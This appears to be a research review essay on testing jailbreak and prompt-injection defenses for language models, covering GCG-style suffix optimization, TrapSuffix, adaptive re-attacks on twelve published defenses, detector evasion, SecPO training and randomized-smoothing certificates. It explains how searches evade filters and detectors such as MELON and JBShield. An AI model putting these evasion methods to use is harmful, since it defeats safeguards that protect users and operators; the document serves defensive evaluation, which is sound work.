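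A sound test of a chatbot keeps only suffixes whose tokens stay the same after conversion to text and back. Feeding the optimizer's token numbers straight into the model is the wrong fix, because some token sequences never result from typed text and no user could send them.

### Better starting points and worse shortlists

The remaining two changes weaken the search. I²-GCG normally starts each request from the suffix it found for the previous one. Without this warm start, success fell from 88.0% to 36.0%, so a fresh search of 100 steps failed on most of the requests that the reference version solved.

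The warm start also gives the attack computation that the step count doesn't include. Each request gets 51,200 candidates, but by the 50th request the suffix may be the product of about 2.5 million more, tried on earlier requests. The comparison therefore can't show that a good starting point is better than a longer search on each request, but it does show that a tester who restarts from filler text every time, as the original GCG does, can badly underestimate what an attacker with many requests could achieve.

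Raising the limit from 100 to 500 steps increased success from 88.0% to 99.3%. Some of that gain may come from the longer version checking complete replies along the way, which lets it stop at a suffix that works. In 500 steps, the attack tries at most 256,000 candidates per request, the same number as a standard GCG run from 2023.

The result for gradients is the most relevant to gradient masking and also the least certain. The mean success rate fell from 88.0% when the attack chose replacement tokens at random to 42.7% when it sampled them from the 256 tokens ranked highest by the gradient.

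The protocol doesn't specify whether "the token gradient" used to rank tokens passes through the filter. Either way, it probably carried little information about the filter. If it came from the language model alone, it ranked tokens by their effect on the affirmative opening and did not account for perplexity. If it passed through a filter that simply blocks or accepts, the slope of that decision was zero almost everywhere, as with the shattered gradients of image defenses. In both cases, the shortlist could fill with tokens that help against the model but that the filter rejects.

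On that explanation, the filter partly caused the drop. Alternatively, GCG's gradient may be a poor guide on any language model. Running both variants on Llama-3 without the filter would help distinguish these explanations. If the gradient did no harm there, the filter would be the likely cause. I-GCG, a version of GCG, succeeded on all 50 requests on the undefended model, which hints that the filter is the cause, but I-GCG differs from I²-GCG in other ways too.

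The size of the drop is also uncertain. The gradient variant reached 82% with one seed, only six points below the reference, but 4% with another. Chen and colleagues give a 95% interval of 36.7 to 53.3 points for the drop, calculated by resampling requests. But the warm start links the requests in a run, since a good suffix found early can help with every later request. The three runs are therefore closer to three observations than to 150. Two of them show large losses, which is a reason to try random candidates, but they are weak evidence for how much using the gradient reduces the attack's success.

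### Changing the loss

Even a search that optimizes well can also fail if it has the wrong objective. GCG tries to make the model likely to begin its reply affirmatively. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, by Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, notes that this is often easy, but that the model frequently goes on without giving a harmful answer. The paper proposes a loss that depends on the meaning of the model's replies instead of one fixed opening.

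*Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* adds a term to the attack's loss that is meant to switch off the mechanism that makes the model refuse. The resulting attack, IRIS, succeeded 25% of the time against the circuit breakers defense, compared with 2.5% for GCG with white-box access. The paper presents IRIS as an attack that transfers even when optimized on one model and one request. If IRIS had less access to the defended model than GCG did, then a black-box attack beat a white-box one, a pattern that made image researchers suspect gradient masking. Here, a poorly chosen loss in GCG is enough to explain the result.

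These gains don't show how much a better optimizer would find on newer models. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, GCG did worse as model size increased. Running a search like I²-GCG on the same models could show whether the larger ones really had fewer adversarial inputs.

### TrapSuffix, a defense aimed at the optimizer

Du and colleagues designed TrapSuffix to obstruct a search deliberately, whereas most defenses that obstruct one do so by accident. They choose 100 rare token patterns as traps, such as a programming word without the space that usually comes before it. They train a small set of added weights on harmful requests followed by random suffixes, some of which contain a trap. The training loss has four parts, plus a term that preserves ordinary abilities.

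1. A suffix with a trap should have a lower attack loss than the same kind of suffix without one. The penalty is max(0, L(trap) − L(no trap) + 0.42), so it disappears once the trap is ahead by 0.42.
2. The attack loss of a suffix with a trap should still be high in absolute terms. A trap can then look better than its neighbors without producing a harmful answer.
3. The gradient should rank a trap above every other token in the vocabulary. GCG builds its shortlist from this ranking, so it will tend to shortlist the traps.
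4. After a trap, the model should give a harmless reply that contains no refusal. An attack that stops when the refusals stop will then quit too early.

The third part is gradient masking by design, because it trains the model's gradient to point towards tokens that the defender has chosen. The defense may still have value, since the second and fourth parts train the model directly against harmful answers, which could remove some adversarial inputs altogether.

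The fourth part clearly worked against AutoDAN. Every suffix that AutoDAN reported as a success on Qwen and Llama-3 turned out to be harmless, as did 96% of those on Vicuna-13B.

### How much TrapSuffix stopped

Du and colleagues report an average attack success rate "below 0.01%" in their abstract, but the average in their results is 0.01 as a fraction, or 1%. Their definition of success excludes any jailbreak whose prompt contains a trap, on the grounds that the defender could trace it. They also count jailbreaks separately, so the excluded ones can be added back. Each rate below covers 300 attempts, 100 on each of three models.

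| Attack | No defense | TrapSuffix, all jailbreaks | TrapSuffix, untraced only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 35% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Probe sampling, a faster GCG | 30% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| AutoDAN | 46% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| JSAA | 85% | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Transfer attack | 69% | 30.3% | 0% |

The transfer attack, which looks for suffixes that work on several models, got harmful answers in 91 of its 300 attempts. All 91 count as defended because the prompts contained traps. A company could block prompts that contain traps, but an attacker who learned the list of forbidden tokens could avoid them. The list would also cause false alarms, because on Vicuna at least a tenth of the ordinary texts that Du and colleagues sampled contained a trap.

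Even with the traced jailbreaks included, the overall rate fell from 53% to about 8%. This large reduction extends to attacks that don't depend on GCG's gradient. However, the judge scored replies from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a jailbreak, even though its instructions describe a 4 as a reply with "explicitly prohibited or unsafe content".

### The adaptive attacks on TrapSuffix

Du and colleagues tried two kinds of adaptive attack, both using GCG on Qwen-2.5-7B, and neither ever succeeded. In one, the attacker knew between 20% and 100% of the traps and avoided them. In the other, the attacker knew all of the traps and ran GCG for 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 steps.

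These attacks were weak. Du and colleagues ran GCG with 64 candidates per step instead of the usual 512. If they kept that setting for the longer runs, 4,000 steps would produce 256,000 candidates, the same number as one ordinary GCG run. The test with forbidden traps used only 25 requests. In another test with 25 requests, GCG succeeded on only four (16%) with no defense. Zero successes in 25 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 11%.

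The same weakness affects Du and colleagues' test of the four parts of the loss. They removed each part in turn, then each pair, and GCG's success rate stayed at zero every time. They take this to mean that the parts protect the model jointly. But the rate was zero even without the first and third parts, the two that make the traps attractive. Either the other parts are enough to protect the model, or an attack that succeeds on four of 25 requests against an undefended model is too weak to show the difference.

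One result from Du and colleagues counts against pure masking. They used the transfer attack to optimize suffixes on each of the three undefended models, then tried them on the defended version. The success rate was zero for every model. If TrapSuffix had only misdirected the search, suffixes found without it should often have worked on the defended models too.

The result would be stronger with a control. Suffixes are fragile, and a different chat template can break them, so almost any further training might do the same. Du and colleagues could train a copy of each model on the ordinary conversations without the traps, then try the old suffixes on it. If the suffixes failed there too, we could learn little about TrapSuffix from their failure on the defended model.

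The attacker could also continue the search from those old suffixes. I²-GCG would suit this because it doesn't use gradients, which the third part of the training can misdirect, and a list of forbidden tokens would keep it away from the traps. If a few replacements restored the jailbreak, that would show the training had moved the adversarial inputs only slightly. If a long search of this kind failed on the defended model but succeeded on the control, that would be evidence of robustness to suffixes.

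The loss would also need to change. TrapSuffix is trained on the same affirmative openings that GCG targets. GCG's average loss was 1.19 with 1,000 steps and 0.95 with 4,000, but it produced no jailbreaks with either. An attacker who saw longer runs lower the loss but still fail would have good reason to try a different loss, such as the one in IRIS or one based on the meaning of the reply. The judge would also have to evaluate the meaning of replies, because TrapSuffix trains the model to give harmless replies without refusing, and a list of ten refusal phrases would count them all as jailbreaks.

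## What happened when published defenses were attacked again

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues got past most of the twelve jailbreak and prompt injection defenses they attacked, although the original papers for most of the twelve had reported attack success rates close to zero. Earlier that year, *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) recounts, Zhan and colleagues tested eight defenses against prompt injection and got past each one more than half the time.

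The original tests were clearly too weak, and the re-attacks turned up both missed inputs and untested ones.

### The twelve defenses

Three of the defenses only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds protective text optimized in advance. Three others, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, retrain the model. The last two teach it to follow the user's instructions and ignore any in the data it reads. Four more are filters, separate classifiers that block text resembling an attack: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.

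The remaining two defenses depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails. MELON runs an assistant twice, replacing the user's request with a request for a summary the second time. If the assistant takes the same action in both runs, such as sending the same email, MELON flags the text because the user's request can't have caused the action.

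### One loop for every attack

Nasr and colleagues describe all their attacks as versions of one loop:

1. Propose new inputs.
2. Score them by running the defended system.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update whatever produces the next proposals.

Nasr and colleagues used GCG only against RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time. An attacker didn't need a better optimizer to break at least that defense.

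In Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement learning attack, a language model without safety training writes an input, receives the reply and the score, and tries again, for five rounds. After 32 sessions on a case, the attack adjusts the model's parameters to make it more likely to write inputs that score well. Nasr and colleagues also gave this model the methods section of the paper that introduced the defense. The attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and in every case they tested against StruQ.

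The new attack also had a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers, where GCG had mostly failed. Schwinn and Geisler's embedding-space attack had already reached the same rate, but ordinary users can't change a model's embeddings. The new attack used text, which they can enter, so it showed that the defense also fails against them.

To beat Data Sentinel, the attack had to evade the detector and also switch the model from one task to another, for example from judging a text's sentiment to detecting spam. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense. The attack's scores were uniformly low in the early rounds, but midway through training it found a few inputs that partly worked and quickly improved them. A tester with a smaller budget could have stopped earlier and reported that the defense worked.

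For most of the other defenses, Nasr and colleagues used an evolutionary search. At each step, Gemini 2.5 Pro generated eight new versions from some earlier attempts and their results. The search tried these on the defended system, and another model scored each from 1 to 10 for progress towards the attacker's goal. The search kept the best attempt for each combination of length and diversity, so that later attempts wouldn't all be variations of one idea. It could make up to 800 attempts per case but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

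The score from 1 to 10 guides the search much as the gradient guides an image attack. With only a yes or no, the search would have no guidance until its first success.

### Static tests and adaptive tests

Nasr and colleagues ran the search on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant uses tools such as email and a calendar, and the attacker hides instructions in the text the tools return. The benchmark's software checks whether the assistant carried out the attacker's action, so the result doesn't depend on how a judge interprets a reply. In earlier tests, attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had success rates as low as 1%, and the search raised these above 95%. Against Meta-SecAlign, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.

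The success rates depended heavily on the model behind the defense. The table compares AgentDojo's static attack, a fixed template, with the search on 80 scenarios.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
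| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, while the search succeeded in 75% of the scenarios. Anyone who added a defense to this model and ran only the static attack would have measured a 0% success rate and might have credited the defense for it.

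Nasr and colleagues conclude that the defenses that only change the prompt don't make a model more robust. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro fit that conclusion. On GPT-5 Mini, however, Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, a difference of about 22 of the 80 scenarios, which is probably too large to be due to chance. Spotlighting may have removed some adversarial inputs or only made them harder to find. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would also give high success rates on GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this, and no success rate on that model exceeded 81%.

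Judging the filters also requires looking at their effect on ordinary work. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks without a defense and 39% with PIGuard. A filter that blocks this much text will stop some attacks for that reason alone.

Figures from different attacks don't show which defense is stronger. The 100% for Circuit Breakers comes from reinforcement learning tested on a set of harmful requests, while the 71% for PIGuard comes from evolutionary search tested on an assistant's actions. Comparisons within the table are fairer, because the search and most of the scenarios were the same. But the search still varied somewhat with the defense. For example, when it attacked a filter, it also received the filter's confidence score.

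### Most winning inputs were readable

The successful AgentDojo inputs that Nasr and colleagues published are ordinary readable text. Many present the attacker's action as an administrative step that the assistant has to complete before it can answer the user. Filters had trouble detecting these texts because they don't look harmful out of context.

Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B without using any information about how the defense worked. When given full details of the defense, it found text that requested the attacker's action only if the assistant was working on the user's real request. MELON's second run, which hides that request, then showed no sign of the attack, and the success rate rose to 95%.

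Most of these inputs had not been tested. The static attack used one template, and a token-level optimizer looking for a short suffix would rarely produce a plausible office memo. The results prove that the defenses were weak, but not that they misdirected a gradient. RPO was the only defense Nasr and colleagues attacked with gradients, and the gradients were good enough in that case.

Data Sentinel is harder to classify, because its inventors had tested it with GCG and reported that the defense missed almost no attacks. GCG could have found the successful text only if it was allowed to use enough tokens. The example Nasr and colleagues published is a full paragraph, so it was probably too long for GCG's search to include.

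### JBShield and missed suffixes

A 2026 re-attack showed more directly that the original test had missed inputs, because both used the same kind of input and the same type of optimizer. The target, JBShield, is a detector that computes two scores for each prompt from a model's internal activations, one for toxic content and one for signs of a jailbreak. It flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. The JBShield paper reported a 0% success rate for a modified GCG attack against the detector on Llama-3-8B.

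Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, point out that JBShield's inventors neither described their loss in detail nor published the code. Derya and Sunar kept GCG's way of choosing and testing token swaps, allowed up to 600 steps, and tried several losses of their own on 100 harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave a harmful reply and JBShield didn't flag the prompt.

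| What the loss tries to reduce | Requests for which the search produced a suffix | Success rate among those suffixes | Successes out of 100 requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's internal signal for refusal | 98 | 6.1% | 6 |
| The jailbreak score | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| The toxic score | 94 | 50.0% | 47 |
| The refusal signal and the toxic score | 88 | 53.4% | 47 |

Over all 100 requests, the combined loss and the loss that targets only JBShield's toxic score each succeeded 47 times, so nearly all the improvement came from targeting that score. Derya and Sunar present the combined loss as the strongest, but their percentages leave out requests for which the search produced no suffix. Reducing JBShield's other score, the jailbreak score, also evaded the detector, but the model then gave no harmful replies.

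When JBShield detects either signal, its second stage alters the model's activations. With this stage on, attacks using the combined loss succeeded 30.7% of the time, or on 27 of the 100 requests. Derya and Sunar also recalibrated the detector with different numbers of example prompts, and the success rate without the second stage stayed between 43.6% and 64.1%.

Working suffixes therefore existed for about half the requests, although the original test had found none. The test probably missed them because it used a poor objective, a problem that had also misled the inventors of several image defenses. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes a similar weakness in other jailbreak detectors. Its adaptive version of GCG adds a penalty specific to each detector, and adaptive attacks reduced the detectors' detection rates to nearly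 zero.

A better optimizer can also find inputs that earlier ones missed. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new token-level optimizers, and the researchers tested them on the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign by trying to make it output one fixed word instead of following the user's instruction. The best new optimizers succeeded every time, while the strongest existing one succeeded 82% of the time even after tuning. The agents had developed the new optimizers on other models with random target texts, so they weren't fitted to Meta-SecAlign. Forcing one word is easier than making an assistant carry out a harmful action, but the comparison shows that the older optimizer missed inputs that worked.

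Derya and Sunar also propose a replacement for JBShield. Their detector measures the refusal signal at three layers and five token positions, and flags a prompt if its 15 values look unlike those of ordinary prompts, whether harmless or harmful. They attacked it themselves with full knowledge of its design. The best version of GCG succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield.

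That 7% comes from a token-level optimizer. PAIR is a different kind of attack, a black-box method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt in fluent language. The new detector missed 21 of 50 PAIR prompts, even though nobody had adapted them to it. The two figures measure different things, since evading a detector doesn't guarantee a harmful reply. Still, the black-box attack evaded the detector far more easily than the white-box attack did, and results of this kind made image researchers suspicious.

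### People compared with automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text that the assistant would read in a tool's output, watched what it did and tried again, without knowing whether a defense was running. The researchers report that participants beat every challenge.

On 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively in 100%. The collective figure counts a scenario as broken if anyone succeeded. If 500 people each had an independent 1% chance, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time. The search ran only once per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues expect restarting it would help considerably, because its runs varied a lot.

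The gap between people and the search is smaller when people are counted individually. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse. These results are good evidence that a crowd finds inputs that a single automated run misses, but weak evidence that a skilled person working alone does better than the search.

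In the contest, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with PromptGuard in front of it, compared with 9.3% on the same task without the filter. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Different people may have attempted the two challenges, or the same people may have reused what they had learned.

MELON was the only one of the five defenses in the contest that lowered the rate of successful submissions on most of the models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, the rate fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. Without that mode, it fell from 5.8% to 0.0% after rounding, which means fewer than one submission in 2,000 succeeded. MELON evidently made attacks harder, though Nasr and colleagues are right that it can be beaten.

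### The inventors of Meta-SecAlign respond

Two of Meta-SecAlign's inventors replied in October 2026, together with Chawin Sitawarin, who had built the search attack for Nasr and colleagues. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) accept that adaptive attacks defeat Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time. They repeated the search on a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, with 800 attempts for each of the 80 AgentDojo scenarios. All three versions of the model received the user's request again after the untrusted text, as in Prompt Sandwiching.

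| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | Static attack | Search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No special training | 26.9% | 81.3% |
| Trained with Meta-SecAlign's method | 2.2% | 78.8% |
| Trained with SecPO | 0.0% | 8.8% |

Meta-SecAlign's training cut the static attack's success by more than 90%, but the search still succeeded in 63 of the 80 scenarios, compared with 65 without the training. This is a replication on a different model, but the attack's designer took part, so the replication is not independent.

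Chen, Peng and colleagues identify two faults in Meta-SecAlign's training. It used only fixed, weak attacks, and its loss kept the model close to its vulnerable starting point. For each attacked input, the training compares a good reply y₊, which does what the user asked, with a bad reply y₋, which follows the injected instruction. If π is the model in training and π₀ the original, the loss is −log σ(m), where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and

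m = β · [log (π(y₊ | attacked) / π₀(y₊ | attacked)) − log (π(y₋ | attacked) / π₀(y₋ | attacked))]

The factor β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as the new model favors the good reply more than the original model did. But the original model often follows injected instructions, so the training uses insecure behavior as its reference. SecPO replaces π₀(y | attacked) with π₀(y | clean), the probability the original model gives the reply when the injection is absent, so the attack no longer affects the reference.

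Fixing the other fault required adversarial training of the kind that had worked for images. During training, a version of PAIR tries up to 240 times to find a strong injection for each example, always attacking the current version of the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, this took 18 hours on 16 high-end GPUs. Chen, Peng and colleagues then reused the injections to train Qwen3.6-27B.

On SEP, a benchmark of instructions hidden in ordinary data, the evolutionary search succeeded 93.7% of the time against Qwen3.6-27B trained as in Meta-SecAlign. Stronger training attacks reduced this to 60.9%, and adding the new loss reduced it to 13.3%. The model also stayed useful, completing 90.7% of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks, compared with 89.7% for the original. In a separate test with instructions written on images, the attacker failed every time, even with 1,600 attempts per case.

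The search still succeeded in seven of the 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The successful attacks often presented the unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task, as did most of those on another benchmark. Chen, Peng and colleagues tested SecPO with attacks that it hadn't seen in training, but language models wrote the text in all the main ones. Outside researchers have had almost no time to attack SecPO, and the paper reports no contest like the one in which people beat every challenge.

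In August 2026, *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues) reported a success rate of 9.0% on SEP under PISmith, an attack that uses reinforcement learning to train a new attacker model for each target. The same attack succeeded 94.0% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. Two months later, Chen, Peng and colleagues attacked the SecOPD model with evolutionary search and succeeded 86.7% of the time. The search had 800 attempts per case and PISmith had ten, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the 9.0% result gave false assurance, even though it came from a strong adaptive attack.

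*PISmith* (2026), which introduced the reinforcement learning attack, had found the opposite pattern on a smaller Meta-SecAlign model. Search attacks had little success, while the trained attacker often succeeded. But it scored the search attacks on a single attempt and the trained attacker on up to ten. No single type of attack was reliably the strongest.

### Other retests from 2026

Two other studies also found that adaptive attacks did better than static ones, but with lower success rates than Nasr and colleagues reported. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful static and adaptive attacks on each of several defenses. On Qwen3-4B, the static attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the adaptive ones 41.8%. PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign had looked strong in the static tests, but adaptive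 attacks on them succeeded up to 50.0% of the time.

*CounterSteer* (2026) used an adaptive search with six rounds. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, it succeeded 67.3% of the time with no defense, 52.7% with a newer version of PromptGuard, 16.6% with PIGuard and 16.0% after training with SecAlign, the method Meta-SecAlign builds on. On Qwen3-30B, it succeeded 36.0% of the time with PIGuard. As in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, PIGuard was harder to beat than PromptGuard. But six rounds is a small search compared with 800 attempts, so the low rates for PIGuard and SecAlign don't contradict the higher ones from 2025.

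### Defenses outside the model

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine setups by having an attacking language model try to extract secrets, revising its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every setup that relied on the defended model to protect itself eventually failed. The only setup that didn't fail used ordinary application code to check each reply before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

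Code can check a reply for a known secret much more easily than it can decide whether an answer is harmful, so this success may not extend to jailbreaks. The count of zero also depends on how the test defined a leak. If the filter and the test both looked only for the secret's exact text, a reply that gave the secret in encoded form could have passed the filter without counting as a leak.

Nasr and colleagues left out another kind of defense because their attack was bound to fail against it in most of their scenarios. CaMeL and similar systems plan the assistant's actions before it reads any untrusted text, so nothing in that text can add an action to the plan, however well an attacker searches for an injection. The assistant therefore can't handle tasks whose next step depends on what it reads, such as following the instructions in an email at the user's request. Nasr and colleagues recommend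 testing such systems on tasks where the untrusted text does affect the plan, since an attacker has some influence there.

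## Randomized defenses and mathematical certificates

I²-GCG had much less success against defenses that randomly alter each prompt before the chatbot reads it. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* tests three of these. Random masking replaces each token with a blank symbol with 25% probability, and random replacement swaps tokens for arbitrary others at the same rate. In both cases, a second model tries to restore the original text. The third defense, SmoothLLM, changes characters. The table gives the share of 50 harmful requests that the chatbots still refused when the attacker added a 20-token suffix.

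| Robustness after I²-GCG | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of four deterministic defenses | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| SmoothLLM | 62% | 68% | 64% |
| Random replacement | 82% | 86% | 82% |
| Random masking | 86% | 88% | 80% |

These figures are empirical upper bounds. The randomness may have stopped many suffixes from working, or it may only have kept the search from finding the ones that still work, as happened with several randomized image defenses.

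### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) based the defense in *SmoothLLM* on the fragility of GCG's suffixes. Altering 10% of a suffix's characters, with some kinds of random change, cut the attack success rate on Vicuna and Llama-2 to below 1%. The defense makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and has the chatbot answer every copy. A judge then decides which answers are jailbreaks. If more than half are jailbreaks, the system returns one of them. Otherwise it returns one of the other answers.

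Robey and colleagues also derive a guarantee. They assume that a suffix stops working exactly when at least k of its characters change. Simple counting then gives s, the probability that a random copy of the prompt fails to jailbreak the chatbot. With N copies, the defense succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) · sᵗ · (1 − s)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 to N

With ten copies and an s of 80%, this is 99.4%. With an s of 40%, it is 37%, slightly worse than with a single copy. Voting therefore strengthens the defense against fragile suffixes but weakens it against sturdy ones.

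The evidence for fragility came from suffixes that GCG had optimized on undefended models, so the optimization did not select for suffixes that survive random changes. An attacker who optimizes against SmoothLLM has a reason to look for suffixes that do, and the formula doesn't rule them out. Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM also resisted adaptive GCG attacks, but I²-GCG later succeeded on 32% to 38% of requests.

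*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces the all-or-nothing assumption with a probabilistic one, fitted to the measured success rates of known attacks. The resulting guarantee is more realistic for those attacks, but a new attack whose suffixes are harder to disrupt could invalidate it. The paper acknowledges that its fitted values may not carry over to other attacks and models, and it covers only models with 7 billion parameters.

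Adding random typing errors to prompts also worsens the model's responses to ordinary users. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes these character changes as effective against GCG and moderately effective against PAIR, but too damaging to normal performance. It instead proposes changes that preserve the prompt's meaning.

### Why noise hinders a greedy search

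At each step, I²-GCG scores 512 candidate suffixes and keeps the one with the lowest loss. If the defense draws new random changes for every run, a candidate can get a low loss because it is a strong suffix or because those changes happened to favor it.

Suppose the random part of each score follows a normal distribution. If all 512 candidates are equally good, the winner's score will be about three standard deviations better than its true value. If one candidate is truly better than the rest by one standard deviation, it will win only about 3% of the time, so the search will usually adopt a candidate that scored well by chance and start the next step from there.

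Averaging each candidate's score over 16 random draws cuts the noise to a quarter and raises that 3% to about 80%, but a 500-step run then needs about 4.1 million forward passes instead of 256,000. Athalye and colleagues used the same remedy against randomized image defenses. It took less computation there because they averaged one gradient per step instead of scoring hundreds of candidates. The description of I²-GCG includes no such averaging, and Chen and colleagues say the attack did not converge reliably on strongly randomized defenses within 1,000 steps.

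Noise can also make a suffix fail. When the defense masks a quarter of the tokens, all 20 tokens of a suffix stay visible only 0.3% of the time. A suffix that needs every token will almost never work unless the second model restores the masked ones. The attacker has to find a suffix that works with several tokens missing, and fewer of these may exist.

### Are the measured figures too high?

Chen and colleagues believe that the true robustness is far lower than their table suggests. Their argument concerns safety detectors, models that label a prompt as harmful or safe. A suffix of twenty tokens is long enough to include an instruction not to answer the request, which arguably makes the whole prompt harmless. They describe a detector with random masking that labels such a prompt as safe. They argue that since a short suffix can change the detector's decision, a search that rarely finds such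 suffixes must be missing many of them.

This example is inconclusive because the table counts a chatbot's refusal as a success for the defense even when the chatbot is just following an instruction not to answer. Chen and colleagues expect that suffixes producing a harmful answer exist for the requests that I²-GCG failed on, but they have not found them.

Their expectation has some support in the search's failure to converge and in the history of image defenses. They also suggest that masking scored higher than SmoothLLM because its extra randomness makes it harder to attack, not because it is safer. But the suffixes that I²-GCG had built on undefended models mostly failed too. Random masking and random replacement kept 86% to 100% robustness against them. If the noise had only misled the search, more of these suffixes should have worked, though they may have failed because they are fragile.

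ICA, a much simpler black-box attack, did better than the white-box I²-GCG on two of the three models. It puts examples of a chatbot complying with harmful requests in front of the real request, without optimizing against the defense. Vicuna's robustness against ICA was 66% without a defense, 30% with random masking and 16% with random replacement. For Llama-3, the figures were 86%, 69% and 73%. But ICA's prompts are much longer than 20 tokens, so they are inputs that I²-GCG did not test rather than suffixes that it missed.

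The judge may have overcounted ICA's successes, because it only checks for refusal phrases and the model that restores the text sometimes turns a harmful request into a harmless one. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a request about breaking into a network became one about logging in. The chatbot answered, and this judge would count the harmless answer as a successful attack.

### What a smoothed detector guarantees

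A certificate avoids the uncertainty about the search, because it covers every input within stated limits. The usual method for large models is randomized smoothing. Take a detector f that gives 1 for a text it flags as harmful and 0 for any other. The smoothed detector g gives the average of f over the noisy versions z of a prompt x:

g(x) = E[f(z)]

Let g(x) be the probability that the detector flags a random noisy version of the prompt x. The system treats the prompt as harmful if g(x) is at least some threshold τ. A certificate with a radius of d tokens proves that g stays at or above τ no matter how an attacker replaces up to d tokens.

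Such a proof is possible because two similar prompts have some noisy versions in common. For example, a harmful request of three tokens, A B C, has eight equally likely versions when the masking probability β is 50%, because each token is either visible or hidden. If the detector flags every version except the one with all three tokens hidden, g is 7/8.

An attacker now replaces C with D. Four of the eight versions of the new prompt hide the last token, so they are identical to four versions of the original. The detector must give identical texts the same result, so it still flags three of these four. Even if it misses all of the other four, g can't fall below 3/8.

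| Tokens replaced | Versions in common | Lowest possible g |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 of 8 | 3/8 |
| 2 | 2 of 8 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1 of 8 | 0 |

In general, the noise hides all d replaced tokens with probability βᵈ. If x′ is the altered prompt, then

g(x′) ≥ g(x) − (1 − βᵈ)

With a threshold of 50%, the certificate in this example doesn't cover even one replaced token. With a threshold of 10%, it covers two.

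On images, smoothing normally adds Gaussian noise to the pixels. The noisy copies of an image and those of a slightly changed version still mostly overlap, so a classifier that is right on 60% of the noisy copies can have a large certified radius at a threshold of 50%. On text with 10% of the tokens masked, a detector that flags 90% of the masked copies may have no certified radius, because replacing a single token removes 90% of the overlap.

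Researchers have therefore looked for kinds of noise that suit text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise has no clear meaning for tokens and that the chat template must stay constant. It proposes Stratified Randomized Ablation. *CluCERT* (2025) combines smoothing with a denoising step guided by clustering.

### Packing a knapsack

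A tester usually estimates g(x) from random samples and doesn't know how the detector treats every noisy version of x, so the certificate must hold for the worst detector with the same g(x).

Chen and colleagues find this worst detector by solving a knapsack problem in which the items are the noisy versions. The flagged versions must have a total probability of g(x) under the original prompt, and the worst detector is the one that meets this requirement with the lowest total probability under the altered prompt. It flags versions in order of the ratio of their altered-prompt probability to their original-prompt probability, lowest first, until their total probability under the original prompt reaches g(x).

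With masking, the altered prompt can't produce any version that shows an original token the attacker has replaced, so these versions have zero weight under it. Their total weight under the original prompt is 1 − βᵈ. The remaining weight has to come from versions that both prompts share, which have the same weight under each. The total weight under the altered prompt is therefore g(x) − (1 − βᵈ), which gives the formula above.

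Random replacement is more complicated because it can turn any text into any other of the same length, so the costs take many values. The packing works in the same way. For the same g(x) and a replacement probability that isn't too high, the radius is at least as large as with masking. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the two radii are usually equal.

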